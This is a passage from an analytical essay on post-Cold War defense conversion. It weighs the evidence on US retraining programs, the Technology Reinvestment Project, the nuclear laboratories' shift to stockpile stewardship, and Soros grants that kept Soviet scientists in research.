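A different plan came from the shipyard's unions, the local EDWAA provider, a nonprofit called the Work and Technology Institute and a group of peace activists. They first asked Electric Boat's parent company, General Dynamics, to discuss making civilian products. When it refused, they set out to improve support for workers losing their jobs.

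Project staff first surveyed companies in the region about their vacancies and the skills they expected to need. They then helped each worker write a portfolio describing their shipyard experience in terms those companies would understand, and compared the worker's skills with the openings. Many workers already had the skills for construction trades and mainly needed a license, so the project worked with the state to get them certified. Others had metalworking or electrical experience and took short courses in computer-controlled machining or fiber-optic installation, which were in demand locally.

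The project addressed two of EDWAA's weaknesses, because counselors considered what people already knew and chose courses with particular vacancies in mind. Unlike Burbank, it did not have to wait for a new industry to develop, because Connecticut manufacturers were already short of skilled workers as many of their own retired.

The evidence that the project worked is weak. Powers and Markusen give no placement rate or wages for participants. They rely on interviews with people involved in the project and on a report from the Work and Technology Institute, which helped run it. The method is plausible, but the claim that it beat ordinary retraining rests on its supporters' judgment. The method was also designed mainly for production workers, whose trades may be easier to certify and describe than an engineer's knowledge of one weapons system.

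### One center in Hartford, sixteen agencies in Los Angeles

The Hartford area had better figures. Pratt & Whitney and Hamilton Standard, both owned by United Technologies, were laying off thousands of aerospace workers there. Leaders of the machinists' union thought the state's services were poor and went to Washington to ask for money themselves. The union then helped oversee $14 million in spending on centers where people could claim unemployment insurance, buy health coverage, have their skills assessed and get referrals to courses. United Technologies paid the salary of a full-time union training coordinator.

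The U.S. Department of Labor evaluation describes what appears to be the same effort, with about $12 million in grants. According to the evaluation, a private company, the Employment and Training Institute, ran the center in East Hartford under a committee of union representatives and managers. Between June 1993 and October 1995, the center enrolled more than 3,500 people and provided training for 1,615 of them. It helped some with health insurance premiums or moving costs, and taught the companies' managers how to tell workers they were being laid off.

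The center placed 89% of its participants, but the evaluation is unclear about who counts as a participant. It describes the figure once as a share of the 1,615 people and elsewhere as the rate for everyone who either went straight into a new job or finished training. The second definition may leave out people who dropped out or were still looking, which would inflate the rate. The evaluators also chose this center partly because it was successful.

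Even so, 89% is high for a region that had recently lost many defense, banking and insurance jobs. The evaluators credited generous funding, intensive services and close cooperation with the two employers. Funding may be the least convincing explanation, because the center does not seem to have been unusually expensive. Twelve million dollars for 3,500 people is about $3,400 each, while EDWAA's national figures for 1995 come to about $4,000 for each person who completed the program. This comparison is rough because the grants and enrollments cover slightly different periods.

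The Los Angeles region had 80 separate and often competing cities, and a laid-off engineer's choice of courses depended on which local agency covered the area. To address this, 16 of these agencies formed a consortium in 1995 with an $18 million federal grant. Participants received vouchers and could choose among 116 approved training providers, while the agencies pooled their buying power and shared methods that seemed to work.

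A wider choice of courses should help engineers, who are less likely to find a suitable one on a short local list. But the consortium had planned to serve 5,000 people and had reached only 500 to 800 when the evaluators described it, partly because companies had delayed layoffs. The evaluators judged it too early to measure results. Powers and Markusen also praised the arrangement, based on an interview with a Labor Department official, but they reported no figures for placements or pay.

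### Teaching as a second career

Retraining can also avoid speculative courses by preparing people for an occupation that already has vacancies. Troops to Teachers, a federal program for people leaving the military, did this with schoolteaching. It offered financial support during training, which ordinary EDWAA participants often lacked. The evaluators did not study how many of its recruits found teaching jobs or stayed in them, but they did study MilCert, a smaller rival program in South Carolina.

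South Carolina schools were short of teachers, especially in mathematics, science and foreign languages, and Clemson University already had a respected certification program. MilCert's goal was to enroll 50 to 75 former military personnel a year and place 98% of them. Part of its $967,891 grant paid for three teaching positions at the university.

About 2,200 people called about the program, and staff reviewed the academic records of 524. Only 34 enrolled over three years, and 11 of those got paid internships or student teaching positions. By 1996 two were teaching in South Carolina, and nine others were expected to find jobs that year. If all 11 became teachers, the grant would have cost about $88,000 per new teacher.

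The group was too small to show much about whether former officers make good teachers, but its size suggests that vacancies alone were not enough to attract people. MilCert offered more personal guidance than Troops to Teachers and a paid internship at the end, but its students had to cover their own tuition and living costs until then. The evaluators thought many potential recruits chose the better-known program instead.

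## The Technology Reinvestment Project: money for companies to convert

Retraining helped people leave defense companies for jobs elsewhere. The alternative was to change what a company made, so that its engineers could move to civilian work without changing employers. President Clinton presented the Technology Reinvestment Project (TRP) as the main federal effort of this kind. It received about $1.3 billion between 1993 and 1996, eight times the budget for retraining private-sector defense workers.

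### How companies got the money

Congress authorized the project in 1992, and the Clinton administration launched it in March 1993. Schmidt (1993) describes its design in *The Technology Reinvestment Project*, a paper for the Congressional Budget Office. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) managed the project and led a council that included NASA, the National Science Foundation and three civilian departments. More than half of the first year's money went to developing "dual-use" technologies, which have both military and civilian uses. Most of the rest paid for advisers to help small manufacturers adopt existing technology, and about 6% went to engineering education.

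Companies usually had to apply in teams with other firms, universities or government laboratories. They had to show that the technology could survive commercially within five years without more federal money, and to pay at least half the cost. Staff time and equipment counted toward their half. Some of the programs also accepted money from other federal agencies, so the government could end up paying for most of a project. Jay Stowsky's *The Dual-Use Dilemma* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997) puts the average award at $5.8 million and the average nonfederal contribution at $1.33 for every TRP dollar.

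One award went to Hi-Shear Technology, a California company with experience in pyrotechnic devices for space and defense. It planned to use the same technology in tools for freeing people from crashed cars, which would give its pyrotechnics experts civilian work. *Technology Reinvestment Project* (Cooper 1995), testimony by a congressional auditor, reports that the company was soon making and selling two metal-cutting tools. But Hi-Shear had found this civilian market partly by dropping pyrotechnics, the skill ARPA wanted to preserve, from one piece of the equipment. ARPA cut the project's funding by $254,000 as a result.

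### From civilian products to weapons supply

In April 1993 Clinton gave the project a second name, "Operation Restore Jobs." Stowsky writes that the officials who ran it never considered it a jobs program. Most doubted that defense contractors could compete in commercial markets. They wanted to pair contractors with commercial firms, so that the same factories could eventually supply both military and commercial customers and the military could buy newer technology at lower prices. A military aircraft could take 20 years to develop and buy, and by then the electronics in the original design would be long obsolete.

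Many early projects had a plausible civilian use. One was a generator for hybrid vehicles, which could make tanks give off less heat and city buses pollute less. But some members of Congress complained that the program was not military enough. In September 1994 Congress required ARPA to give the armed services seats on the council and a part in choosing topics and projects. In April 1995 it required their representatives to hold a majority on the selection panels and the Pentagon to report which military need each new project addressed. ARPA stopped soliciting proposals for engineering education and for help to small manufacturers, because those had the weakest connection to defense.

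The project's annual budget fell from $472 million in 1993 to $397 million, $220 million and then $195 million. Congress ended the project in fiscal year 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD's Dual-Use Strategy* (1997). The government had started by offering weapons makers a way into civilian products, but a successor program with $85 million in 1997 concentrated on adapting commercial technology for military use.

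It is unclear how much of the money served conversion. Greg Bischak, a conversion advocate writing for Foreign Policy In Focus, puts the share at 20%. Powers and Markusen use the same figure, from a study that Bischak co-wrote. Cooper's team examined 11 randomly chosen projects and found that six addressed military needs directly and five indirectly. This finding is compatible with the 20% estimate, since a dual-use project can meet a military need and still lead to a civilian product. The estimate therefore depends on how strictly one defines conversion.

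### "This isn't about jobs"

Labor unions hoped that the TRP would replace some of the jobs their members were losing. They persuaded Congress to let unions apply for grants, but could not persuade it to make job retention a criterion for awards or to offer extra money to companies that kept or added workers. Powers and Markusen report that officials told the unions "this isn't about jobs." Their source was the president of a union local in Massachusetts, so this is the union side's account, but it agrees with what writers sympathetic to the managers said.

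ARPA had practical reasons for its position. The money came from the defense budget, so managers had to justify each award by its military value. Many of the technologies were years from production, and until then they created mostly research jobs. The TRP was also too small to replace many of the lost jobs. Schmidt estimated that it would add about $0.5 billion to federal spending authority in 1997, when the defense budget would be about $77 billion lower than in 1992.

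The project's defenders think it should be judged as a technology program, and by that standard it did fairly well. Congress had earmarked about a quarter of the first year's money for particular technologies or projects, but the council held an open competition anyway. Stowsky found the awards almost free of political favoritism. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies later reviewed 112 of the 133 technology development projects. According to a summary by SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, the review found that 33% of the projects had moved into military use, compared with an estimated 18% for traditional defense research. It also found that 33% had reached the commercial market and another 61% were expected to do so soon.

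ARPA itself paid for that review, and the 61% was only a forecast. It is also unclear how much of the research depended on the grants, because many recipients told the government that TRP money had only sped up an investment they were already planning.

The law also complicates the defenders' argument, because Congress had listed preserving technical skills and retraining displaced workers among the purposes of its conversion programs. ARPA, however, did not score proposals against each purpose separately. The administration deserves criticism for promising jobs through an agency with little interest in creating them, but the shortage of jobs is poor evidence that ARPA chose bad technology.

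### Research money without a buyer

A research grant can get a company to a working prototype, but the company needs customers before it can hire people to build the product. Powers and Markusen argue that the lack of customers was the main flaw in the government's technology policy. They call for adding "demand pull," meaning public purchases or regulations that create a market, to the "push" of research money.

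Earlier military technologies had both. In the early 1960s, military and space programs made up 90% of the market for integrated circuits, and the government paid premium prices. By the end of the 1970s, the military share was below 10% because commercial demand had grown much faster. Airmail contracts similarly gave aircraft makers an early market in the 1920s.

The TRP had no civilian equivalent. The Pentagon was likely to buy hybrid military vehicles, but no civilian agency planned to buy hybrid buses. The project also funded CALSTART, a California electric vehicle consortium. The machinists' union, a founding member, had run a retraining project in Burbank that failed for the same lack of buyers. Powers and Markusen's study listed 12 possible markets for defense companies. Alternative vehicles ranked last, at a little over $1 billion a year, and telecommunications ranked first, at more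 than $50 billion.

Powers and Markusen cite federal highway spending under the Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act as a small example of demand pull, the approach they prefer. When the government orders a road or a traffic control system, the contractor has a paying customer from the start and can hire people to do the work. Because they mention the program only briefly and don't say how many jobs it created or how many defense workers got them, the example doesn't show that demand pull worked for defense workers.

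Connecticut tried to connect defense firms with this kind of demand through a state program that ran workshops on selling to other government projects, including computerized highway systems and NASA, where the business climate resembled the one the firms knew. Powers and Markusen report that several small companies became better able to compete for large supply contracts that had been out of reach, but they give no figures.

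Government purchases as large as the lost weapons orders would have been expensive. Bischak calculates that 80% of the $81 billion in defense savings between 1993 and 1997 went to reducing the federal deficit instead. A guaranteed buyer can also support a product that nobody else wants, and the jobs then disappear when the government stops buying. This didn't happen with integrated circuits because commercial customers soon wanted them too.

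### Why defense firms struggled in civilian markets

Many defense contracts were "cost-plus", meaning the government reimbursed the contractor's costs and added a fee. Suppose a company expects a product to cost $100 and wants to earn $10, but the actual cost is $120. Under a cost-plus contract with a fixed fee, it receives $130 and still earns $10. If it had sold the product commercially for $110, it would have lost $10. Managers and engineers who had spent their careers on cost-plus contracts had little practice at keeping costs down.

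Defense firms were also used to slower product cycles, which lasted decades, compared with months for commercial products, according to a comparison by the machinists' union. They made large technical leaps to meet the Pentagon's specifications, while their commercial competitors made frequent small improvements and paid more attention to the manufacturing process. Few defense managers had marketing experience. Raising money was also difficult, because many contractors had tried commercial products in the 1970s and failed.

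According to Schmidt, contractors usually had to give the Pentagon their ownership claims to technical data, which could prevent them from using a military technology in a civilian product. Special accounting, auditing and secrecy rules also gave companies a reason to keep their military and civilian divisions apart. The TRP removed some of these obstacles by using agreements outside the normal procurement rules. Recipients could keep their intellectual property, but the government could take it over if they failed to commercialize it within a set period.

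The separation was not complete. The Congressional Research Service notes that a company might keep its military and civilian work apart in just one of research, administration or production, and combine them in the other two. It adds that nobody knew how common each arrangement was.

Some companies had little reason to convert. Northrop Grumman increased the defense share of its sales from 81% to 89% between 1989 and 1997. Its workforce shrank by 26%, yet its stock returned 31% a year, about twice as much as the S&P 500. The government was also helping to pay for defense mergers and promoting arms exports, which made staying in defense more attractive to large contractors.

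### The case for letting companies shrink

Many economists thought contractors should not convert at all. A weapons maker's factories, security clearances and knowledge of Pentagon rules are worth little in a civilian market. Its engineers may be worth a lot, but mainly to companies that already know how to sell there. On this view, a subsidy for conversion keeps skilled people in an organization that will probably fail, when they could move to a growing one. Schmidt also questions whether it is fair to tax healthy companies to help badly managed ones.

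Hughes Electronics, one of the most successful converters, supports part of this argument. It reduced its dependence on defense from 75% in 1990 to 40% in 1995, partly through new products such as home satellite dishes, and its revenue grew faster than inflation. But it also laid off more than 14,000 workers, so a company can evidently convert without keeping its people.

Firms that expanded into new markets, however, generally kept their sales stable and avoided layoffs, according to research cited by Powers and Markusen. Expansion may not be the reason, because stronger firms may have been more likely to try it.

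The economists' argument also depends on where people go after leaving. On average, California aerospace workers who moved into services took a substantial pay cut. Letting a company shrink may be the best use of public money and still hurt an engineer whose skills few other employers want.

### Training people before a layoff

A few smaller programs trained people while they still had jobs. Participants kept their salaries, so they did not have to abandon courses for lack of income, as many laid-off workers did. Companies tend to provide too little of this training because a competitor can hire the trained worker without having paid for it. Public funding can make up some of the shortfall.

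Massachusetts already had an agency, the Industrial Services Program, for communities affected by plant closures. It first helped 10 defense companies look for commercial customers, and learned that managers and workers also needed training in teamwork and quality control. Many production workers needed help with reading and mathematics. The agency then used a Department of Labor grant to train people at 20 firms that already had plans to move away from defense.

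Powers and Markusen report the results of this project and three others, most of them with federal labor funding:

| Project | Firms trained | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 20 | 16 finished the planned training, and most avoided layoffs during it |
| Long Island, New York | 12 | 243 jobs created and 458 retained; six firms developed new commercial products |
| Sargent Controls, Arizona | not clear | The company became 50% commercial, largely by acquiring another business |
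| St. Louis | 16 | Some firms developed commercial products, but the project had set no benchmarks |

None of these results has a comparison group. The Massachusetts firms had plans before the training began, so they might have avoided layoffs without it. Counting "jobs retained" also requires guessing how many people the company would otherwise have dismissed. Nobody measured whether the training helped workers who later lost their jobs, which would have been the best test of its value to workers.

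Most of the courses taught general manufacturing methods, such as inventory management and statistical quality control. They may have made a production worker more employable, but they would not have turned a missile engineer into a specialist in another field.

Even useful training could depend on a few sympathetic managers. At H.R. Textron in Burbank, the machinists' union and the company worked together to adapt military control devices for commercial aircraft. Productivity in the pilot division rose 20%, and employment at the company stopped falling. The partnership collapsed after the managers who supported it moved to another site and their replacements returned to more traditional methods.

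## The US nuclear weapons laboratories: the same scientists on a new task

Defense companies that wanted to convert to civilian work had to find new customers, but the three laboratories that designed America's nuclear weapons belonged to the Department of Energy and could ask the government for new work. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore designed the nuclear explosives, and Sandia engineered the rest of the weapon. An article in The American Prospect (1992) about converting the laboratories to civilian research put their staff at about 27,000 scientists and technicians.

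After nuclear testing stopped in 1992, the laboratories found two new kinds of work for their scientists. One was joint research with private companies, but this work lost its funding after growing quickly. The other was maintaining existing warheads without nuclear tests, under a program called Stockpile Stewardship.

### What the laboratories lost with testing

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson began fieldwork at Livermore in 1987. In an essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, he describes nuclear tests, rather than weapons, as the laboratory's main product. Factories elsewhere built the weapons once a round of tests had settled a design.

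A single nuclear test could take several years, hundreds of people and tens of millions of dollars. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (McNamara, 2006), an ethnography of Los Alamos, describes the steps. Designers proposed an experiment, and engineers and machinists built the device along with a rack to hold it and its instruments. Crews lowered the rack into a hole in the Nevada desert, filled the hole and set off the device. New designers learned the work by taking on more responsibility with each test.

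Congress imposed a moratorium on nuclear testing in 1992, and Los Alamos carried out the last US test before it on September 23. Between 1993 and 1995 the laboratory cut its workforce from about 15,600 to fewer than 12,500. "The whole place was in free-fall," one geophysicist recalled. The laboratory hired about 115 scientists and engineers from 1993 to 1996, while more than 400 left.

### Joint research with companies

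A 1989 law allowed the laboratories to sign cooperative research and development agreements, or CRADAs, with outside partners. Under a CRADA, scientists from a laboratory and a company worked on the same project, and the two sides negotiated in advance who would own any inventions. The company could help pay for the laboratory's research, but the laboratory could not give money to the company.

The money Congress set aside for these partnerships at the weapons laboratories and factories grew from $19 million in fiscal year 1991 to $214 million in 1995, then fell to $100 million in 1996 and to nothing by 2001, according to *Technology Transfer* (2002), an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO). The table totals the audit's figures for the three laboratories.

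| Fiscal year | Active CRADAs | Energy Department money for CRADAs | Research contracts paid for entirely by outside customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 105 | $16 million | 101 |
| 1995 | 576 | $194 million | 160 |
| 1998 | 358 | $62 million | 436 |
| 2001 | 298 | $21 million | 749 |

The number of CRADAs fell by almost half after 1995. (GAO's text gives a drop of more than 60%, which doesn't match its own counts.) Congress had expected research managers to replace the special fund with money from their regular budgets. Most would not, because they were responsible for the stockpile and doubted that the partnerships helped with it.

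Companies then had to either pay the laboratory's costs as well as their own or lose the project. Sandia ended 18 agreements early in fiscal year 2000. Scientists told the auditors it was frustrating to spend months winning over a company's managers and then lose the funding.

The contracts in the last column kept growing, but they were probably less useful to a scientist considering a civilian career. The customer paid for a defined piece of work, and the laboratory's scientists typically did not work closely with the customer's researchers. Even the CRADAs may have done more to keep people at the laboratories than to move them out. Officials interviewed for GAO's earlier *Technology Transfer* audit (2001) said the agreements helped the laboratories recruit and retain experienced staff.

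### The Galvin task force

The Energy Department asked a task force to consider what its laboratories should do. Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola, chaired it, and most of the members were executives or academic scientists. The task force concluded in *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, 1995) that developing technology mainly to benefit private companies was "not an appropriate mission" for the laboratories. It accepted joint projects that also served the laboratories' existing work in security, energy, the environment or basic science.

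Physics Today described this as opposition to the Clinton administration, which wanted the laboratories to help make American industry more competitive. In the next fiscal year, Congress began phasing out the partnership fund and ended the Technology Reinvestment Project.

The task force thought the laboratory system was too large and that the laboratories could not realistically keep their size by claiming new missions. It wanted the weapons laboratories to concentrate on maintaining the stockpile. Its first priority for that work was attracting and retaining skilled people, ahead of inspecting the weapons.

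The task force did not want to keep everyone where they were, though. Livermore was responsible for only four of the eleven weapon designs in the stockpile, and it recommended moving Livermore's stockpile work to the other laboratories over about five years. Livermore would have kept enough design skill to work on problems such as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. In the end, Livermore kept its weapons work and got one of the largest new research machines.

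### The same money for not testing

Stockpile Stewardship began with an offer from one of the laboratory directors. The 1992 moratorium allowed up to 15 more nuclear tests before a permanent ban, and in May 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary invited the directors to explain why they needed the tests. She also invited three physicists who supported a ban, including Ray Kidder, a veteran weapons designer at Livermore.

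Gusterson interviewed ten people who attended the meeting. Their accounts differ, but all agree it went badly for the directors. On the second afternoon, one director volunteered that the laboratories could keep the stockpile reliable without tests if they received the same resources as before.

The new program's budget started at $4.5 billion a year and had passed $8 billion by the mid-2010s, although much of that growth only kept up with inflation. The initial budget was about 23 times what the Energy Department spent on the three laboratories' CRADAs in their best year. The comparison is loose because the program's budget also paid for expensive new facilities, but it shows that the program could support thousands of weapons scientists and the CRADAs could not. Russian weapons scientists, whose government could barely pay them, had no comparable offer.

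The program also had a guaranteed buyer, which most conversion projects lacked. The government still wanted working nuclear weapons, and only these laboratories could vouch for them.

### Which skills carried over

In a modern warhead, chemical explosives crush a plutonium core, called a pit, until it starts a nuclear chain reaction. The energy from that first stage sets off a second, more powerful one. During the Cold War the laboratories regularly replaced old warheads with new designs, but the warheads that remain have to stay in service indefinitely. Their parts age, including the plutonium, which damages its own structure as it decays and can develop small voids.

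Stewardship scientists have to find these changes and decide whether they matter. They inspect warheads from the stockpile and use computer programs to simulate the effects of any defect. They check the programs against records of old tests and against new experiments that reproduce part of what happens in a nuclear explosion. If a defect looks serious, engineers replace or redesign the part. Every year the laboratories have to certify that each type of weapon still works.

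| Skill | Use during the testing era | Use in stewardship |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicting how a new design would perform | Predicting whether an aged or repaired warhead would still work |
| Diagnostics | Measuring underground nuclear explosions | Taking X-ray images of implosions and measuring small plutonium experiments |
| Materials science | Developing materials for new weapons | Working out how plutonium and other materials age |
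| Physics of extreme heat and pressure | Designing the nuclear stages and studying them in tests | Reproducing some of the conditions with lasers and electrical pulses |

New equipment made the change easier. Livermore got the National Ignition Facility, the most powerful laser in the world, and Los Alamos got a machine for studying implosions. The laboratories also bought some of the fastest supercomputers. The new machines probably helped morale, because designers already valued their equipment. According to a review in MIT Technology Review, one designer described Livermore to Gusterson as "the ultimate toy shop."

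Designers who joined the stewardship program moved to a similar task with the same employer, which was roughly the move that cost workers least in the earlier wage example. They kept their security clearances, colleagues and knowledge of particular warheads. People whose work was specific to the test site, such as drilling crews and engineers who ran the explosions, had less to carry over.

Nuclear tests had also shown whose judgment to trust, and designers lost that when testing ended. A senior designer at Los Alamos told McNamara that lawyers have a bar exam and doctors have medical boards, whereas weapons designers had nuclear tests, and wondered who would certify the next generation of experts. Another designer, since retired, compared an inexperienced colleague using a simulation code to a drunk driver who is too confident to notice the danger.

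In 2012 the Energy Department complained that experiments at the National Ignition Facility were producing less energy than simulations predicted, which gave some reason to worry about the codes. The gap shows why simulation alone could not replace experiments, though it doesn't mean that the same codes were wrong about existing warheads, for which the laboratories also had test records.

To preserve what older designers knew, the laboratories archived drawings and reports, interviewed experts and set up training courses. Los Alamos used CRADAs with companies such as IBM and Xerox to develop electronic archives, although these agreements were meant to bring weapons technology into civilian industry.

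### Steady funding, continuing worries about staff

The new money ended the steep decline at Los Alamos, but complaints about staffing continued. Congress created the Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise, which made 12 recommendations for recruiting and keeping people. In 2001 a panel that assessed the nuclear stockpile for Congress found "deep morale and personnel problems." Two of its five members, John Foster and Harold Agnew, had directed Livermore and Los Alamos respectively, so they knew the laboratories well but were hardly neutral about their importance.

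A later audit, GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2005), was more positive and judged the efforts to recruit and retain people with critical skills "generally effective." It covered all eight sites in the weapons complex, which employed about 10,200 such workers in fiscal year 2003. About 37% of them were older than 51 and would reach the usual retirement age within ten years. Replacing them was difficult because security clearances took a long time and the pool of qualified candidates was shrinking.

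Even a well-funded program could become a stressful place to work. *Nuclear Weapons Scientists Are Sad* (Aftergood, 2013) quotes an internal Livermore report that linked low morale to fewer resources and more demanding requirements, but the report's writers were passing on what they had heard and had not measured morale. *Is the National Nuclear Enterprise Workforce Postured to Modernize the Triad?* (Werber, Klotz and colleagues) describes recruitment and retention as a continuing concern since the end of the Cold War.

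These sources measure whether the program had enough staff, not whether individual scientists were better off. A shortage of designers is a problem for the government, but it can strengthen the position of the designers who remain. The people most likely to have lost out were those who left during the cuts and the graduates Los Alamos would otherwise have hired in the mid-1990s.

### Whether stewardship was a good use of the scientists

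Supporters argue that stewardship allowed the United States to give up testing without losing confidence in its weapons. Weitz (2012) reported that officials, independent scientists and outside experts at a workshop widely agreed that the laboratories knew more about the weapons than they had during the testing era. That knowledge makes the laboratories more likely to find a defect before it becomes serious.

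The stewardship program also made a test ban acceptable to the laboratories. In the 1980s they had successfully argued that they needed tests to keep weapons reliable. Within a decade, Gusterson writes, they had built an internal consensus that they could do so without tests. President Clinton would have found it much harder to support a permanent ban if the government's own experts had continued to oppose it. The Senate nevertheless rejected the test ban treaty in 1999.

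Greg Mello, Andrew Lichterman and William Weida called the program a political payoff in *The Stockpile Stewardship Charade*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology. They argued that demand for the laboratories' services had fallen and that the government had created more. They wanted to cut several projects they considered weakly justified, and warned that some of the work could start another arms race.

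Kidder, who had argued at the 1993 meeting that further tests were unnecessary, thought it would be cheaper for the government to replace aging weapons with identical copies of designs that had already passed tests, much as Russia later did. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the weapons programs, made the same criticism. Stewardship scientists instead refurbish warheads in ways that gradually change them, so the government needs designers to judge whether the changes are safe. Making exact copies would still have required expertise, especially in manufacturing, but probably fewer designers and less new equipment.

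The Los Alamos Study Group's *Stockpile Stewardship* describes how little the government did to test this alternative. When the Energy Department asked JASON, a group of independent scientists, to review the program, it did not ask which parts were necessary, whether another approach would work, or how many scientists the laboratories needed. The Study Group campaigns against nuclear weapons, but its complaint is specific, and it makes a favorable review by JASON weaker evidence that the program had to be so large.

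A more serious accusation is that stewardship preserved the ability to design new weapons under another name. The best evidence is the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design the government proposed in the 2000s. The laboratories planned to certify it without a nuclear test, which would have been difficult if their designers had all retired or moved to other fields.

Stewardship kept people who could design a new warhead, but its research also weakened the case for building one. The Bush administration had based much of its argument for the new warhead on the difficulty of remaking plutonium pits. In 2006 Livermore and Los Alamos concluded that the existing pits would last more than 85 years, according to the Arms Control Association. Congress later stopped funding the warhead.

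Physicists are still arguing about the stockpile stewardship program. In *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?*, Prager and Córdova Carrizales (2026) raise that question partly to help scientists decide what to work on.

### Sparing careers and keeping the old capability

Much of a weapons designer's knowledge is tacit, learned through experience and impossible to write down in full. McNamara discusses a 1995 argument by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi that, without testing, this knowledge might disappear as designers retired. Nuclear weapons would then become, in a limited sense, "uninvented." A government that wanted this would have to let the designers disperse. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, similarly argues that making disarmament hard to reverse requires dismantling the institutions behind the weapons and letting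 tacit knowledge erode.

Stewardship protected the designers' careers by keeping them together, paying them to use their old skills and recruiting people for them to teach. This also preserved much of the capability to design weapons. Some of it was still lost. By the Los Alamos Study Group's estimate, the laboratories lost about a third of their weapons designers after the Cold War, and the government closed most of its production sites. Eliminating the rest would have required breaking up the teams whose jobs the program had saved.

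The government wanted to keep its weapons capability. The Galvin task force called for a structure that could expand again if a threat returned, and Physics Today's *The big science of stockpile stewardship* describes experiments with plutonium as a way to maintain expertise in testing. An organization that transferred researchers in-house without trying to maintain their old skills might lose more of those skills, but it would still have people who could return to their former work fairly quickly.

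Few of the designers seem to have wanted the country to lose its weapons capability. Gusterson found that many at Livermore were convinced their work was moral, according to the University of California Press page for *Nuclear Rites*, his book on the fieldwork, so they could move to stewardship without changing their minds about nuclear weapons. An AI researcher who leaves capabilities work because it seems dangerous has more reason to care what the employer can still do with the researcher's old skills, and whether the new safety work will also advance capabilities.

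## Grants and civilian jobs for former Soviet weapons scientists

American weapons designers could stay at their laboratories because their government kept paying for their work, which Russia's government could not afford to do. State funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a 2004 lecture by Deborah Ball, a security analyst at Livermore. Some scientists earned $7 a month or less (Ganguli 2011, *Saving Soviet Science*), and others went unpaid for long stretches.

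In 1988, three years before the Soviet collapse, the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had about 27% of the world's scientists and engineers, slightly more than North America, and military fields had received the most money and people. Between 1991 and 1993, Russia lost about a third of its researchers in industry and higher education, while the Academy of Sciences, which did most of the basic research, lost only 6.5%.

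Western governments worried most about the weapons experts. According to the Arms Control Association, they feared that poverty would tempt these experts to sell their skills to countries such as Iran and North Korea. In response, some foreign donors paid scientists to do research where they already worked, and others tried to create commercial jobs for them.

### Five hundred dollars for three papers

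The financier George Soros announced the International Science Foundation in December 1992, with $100 million to spend over two years. *Science in the New Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that Soviet institutes had received block grants from above, and individual scientists could not apply for funding of their own. Soros wanted to bypass the senior scientists who controlled the block grants, according to Goodman's *Noted Researchers Laud Donation To Russian Science*.

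The foundation's first program gave emergency grants and paid out within four months of being announced. That left no time for expert reviews, so the foundation instead required three papers published since 1988 in international or leading Soviet journals. Applicants listed the papers and signed a statement that they intended to spend most of 1993 on their current research. They also had to confirm that they had not worked abroad for more than three months in 1992 and had earned no more than $1,000 that year. Every applicant who met these conditions got $500.

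Ganguli estimates that $500 was about a year's salary for a scientist at the time. By the mid-1990s a mid-level researcher earned about $100 a month, according to the National Academies, so the same amount would have covered only five months.

The foundation did not check what recipients did with the money. It also gave $1,000 to each of about 2,000 research teams whose leaders had published in the most cited journals. Each leader divided the money among up to four colleagues, but could not choose a boss or a close relative.

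### Scientists on either side of the cutoff

It is usually hard to tell whether a research grant does any good. People who win grants tend to publish more afterward, but they were often better scientists to begin with. The foundation's crude rule let Ganguli avoid this problem because it separated some scientists who were otherwise nearly identical.

Ganguli gives the example of two Moscow physicists who each published two papers in 1992 and one several years earlier. The physicist whose early paper came out in 1988 was eligible for a grant, but the other's came out in 1987 and was too old to count. Neither could have known at the time that the year would matter. If, across many such scientists, those who narrowly qualified later did better than those who narrowly missed out, the grant is the likely reason.

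| | Earliest of three papers in 1987 (just missed) | Earliest of three papers in 1988 (just eligible) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists in the comparison | 386 | 543 | |
| Received the $500 grant | 11% | 26% | 15 points |
| Average papers, 1994–1997 | 1.65 | 1.97 | 0.32 |
| Average papers, 1998–2002 | 1.86 | 2.33 | 0.47 |
| Still publishing, 1998–2002 | 49.5% | 55.4% | 5.9 points |

Many eligible scientists never applied. Some who look ineligible appear among the recipients, mainly because the original applications no longer exist and Ganguli had to match names to a database of publications. Eligibility therefore raised the chance of having a grant by only 15 percentage points. If it changed nothing else, those 15 points have to account for the whole difference in output, and

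effect of a grant = difference in average outcome ÷ difference in share with a grant

For 1994–1997 this gives 0.32 ÷ 0.15, or about 2.1 extra papers per grant. Ganguli's main estimates use a larger group of 2,602 scientists and adjust for trends over time and career length. They are 1.9 extra papers in 1994–1997 and 2.9 in 1998–2002. Scientists just below the cutoff published 3.5 papers over the whole period, so the grant more than doubled output, at a cost of about $100 per extra paper.

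Ganguli counted people as still in science if they published at least once in a given period. By this measure, the grant made no clear difference in the first four years, but it raised the share still in science in 1998–2002 by about 41 percentage points. The delay is puzzling because the grant covered about a year's salary. Ganguli suggests that the money may have carried people through the worst of the crisis and kept them in touch with other researchers. It may also have given them a reputation that helped them win later grants.

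The size of the effect is uncertain, with a conventional margin of error of about 7 to 74 points around the estimate of 41. Dividing by 0.15 also magnifies any difference between the groups that the grant didn't cause. The eligible scientists had already published slightly more between 1978 and 1986, 4.1 papers against 3.8. That gap could be due to chance, but dividing it by 0.15 would turn it into an apparent effect of almost two papers.

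Ganguli checked for such problems in several ways. Output did not jump at a false cutoff of four papers, where scientists on both sides were eligible, or after a false eligibility period ten years earlier. In another analysis, which compared each scientist's output before and after 1993, the eligible group's output rose by about 20% a year relative to the group that just missed eligibility, but this result was only weakly distinguishable from zero. It is smaller than the main estimate partly because most of the eligible group never got a grant.

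*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017), the published version, reports more than 28,000 recipients and reaches the same broad conclusions. The grants more than doubled publications for scientists near the cutoff, kept more of them in research and had lasting effects.

### Where the money mattered most

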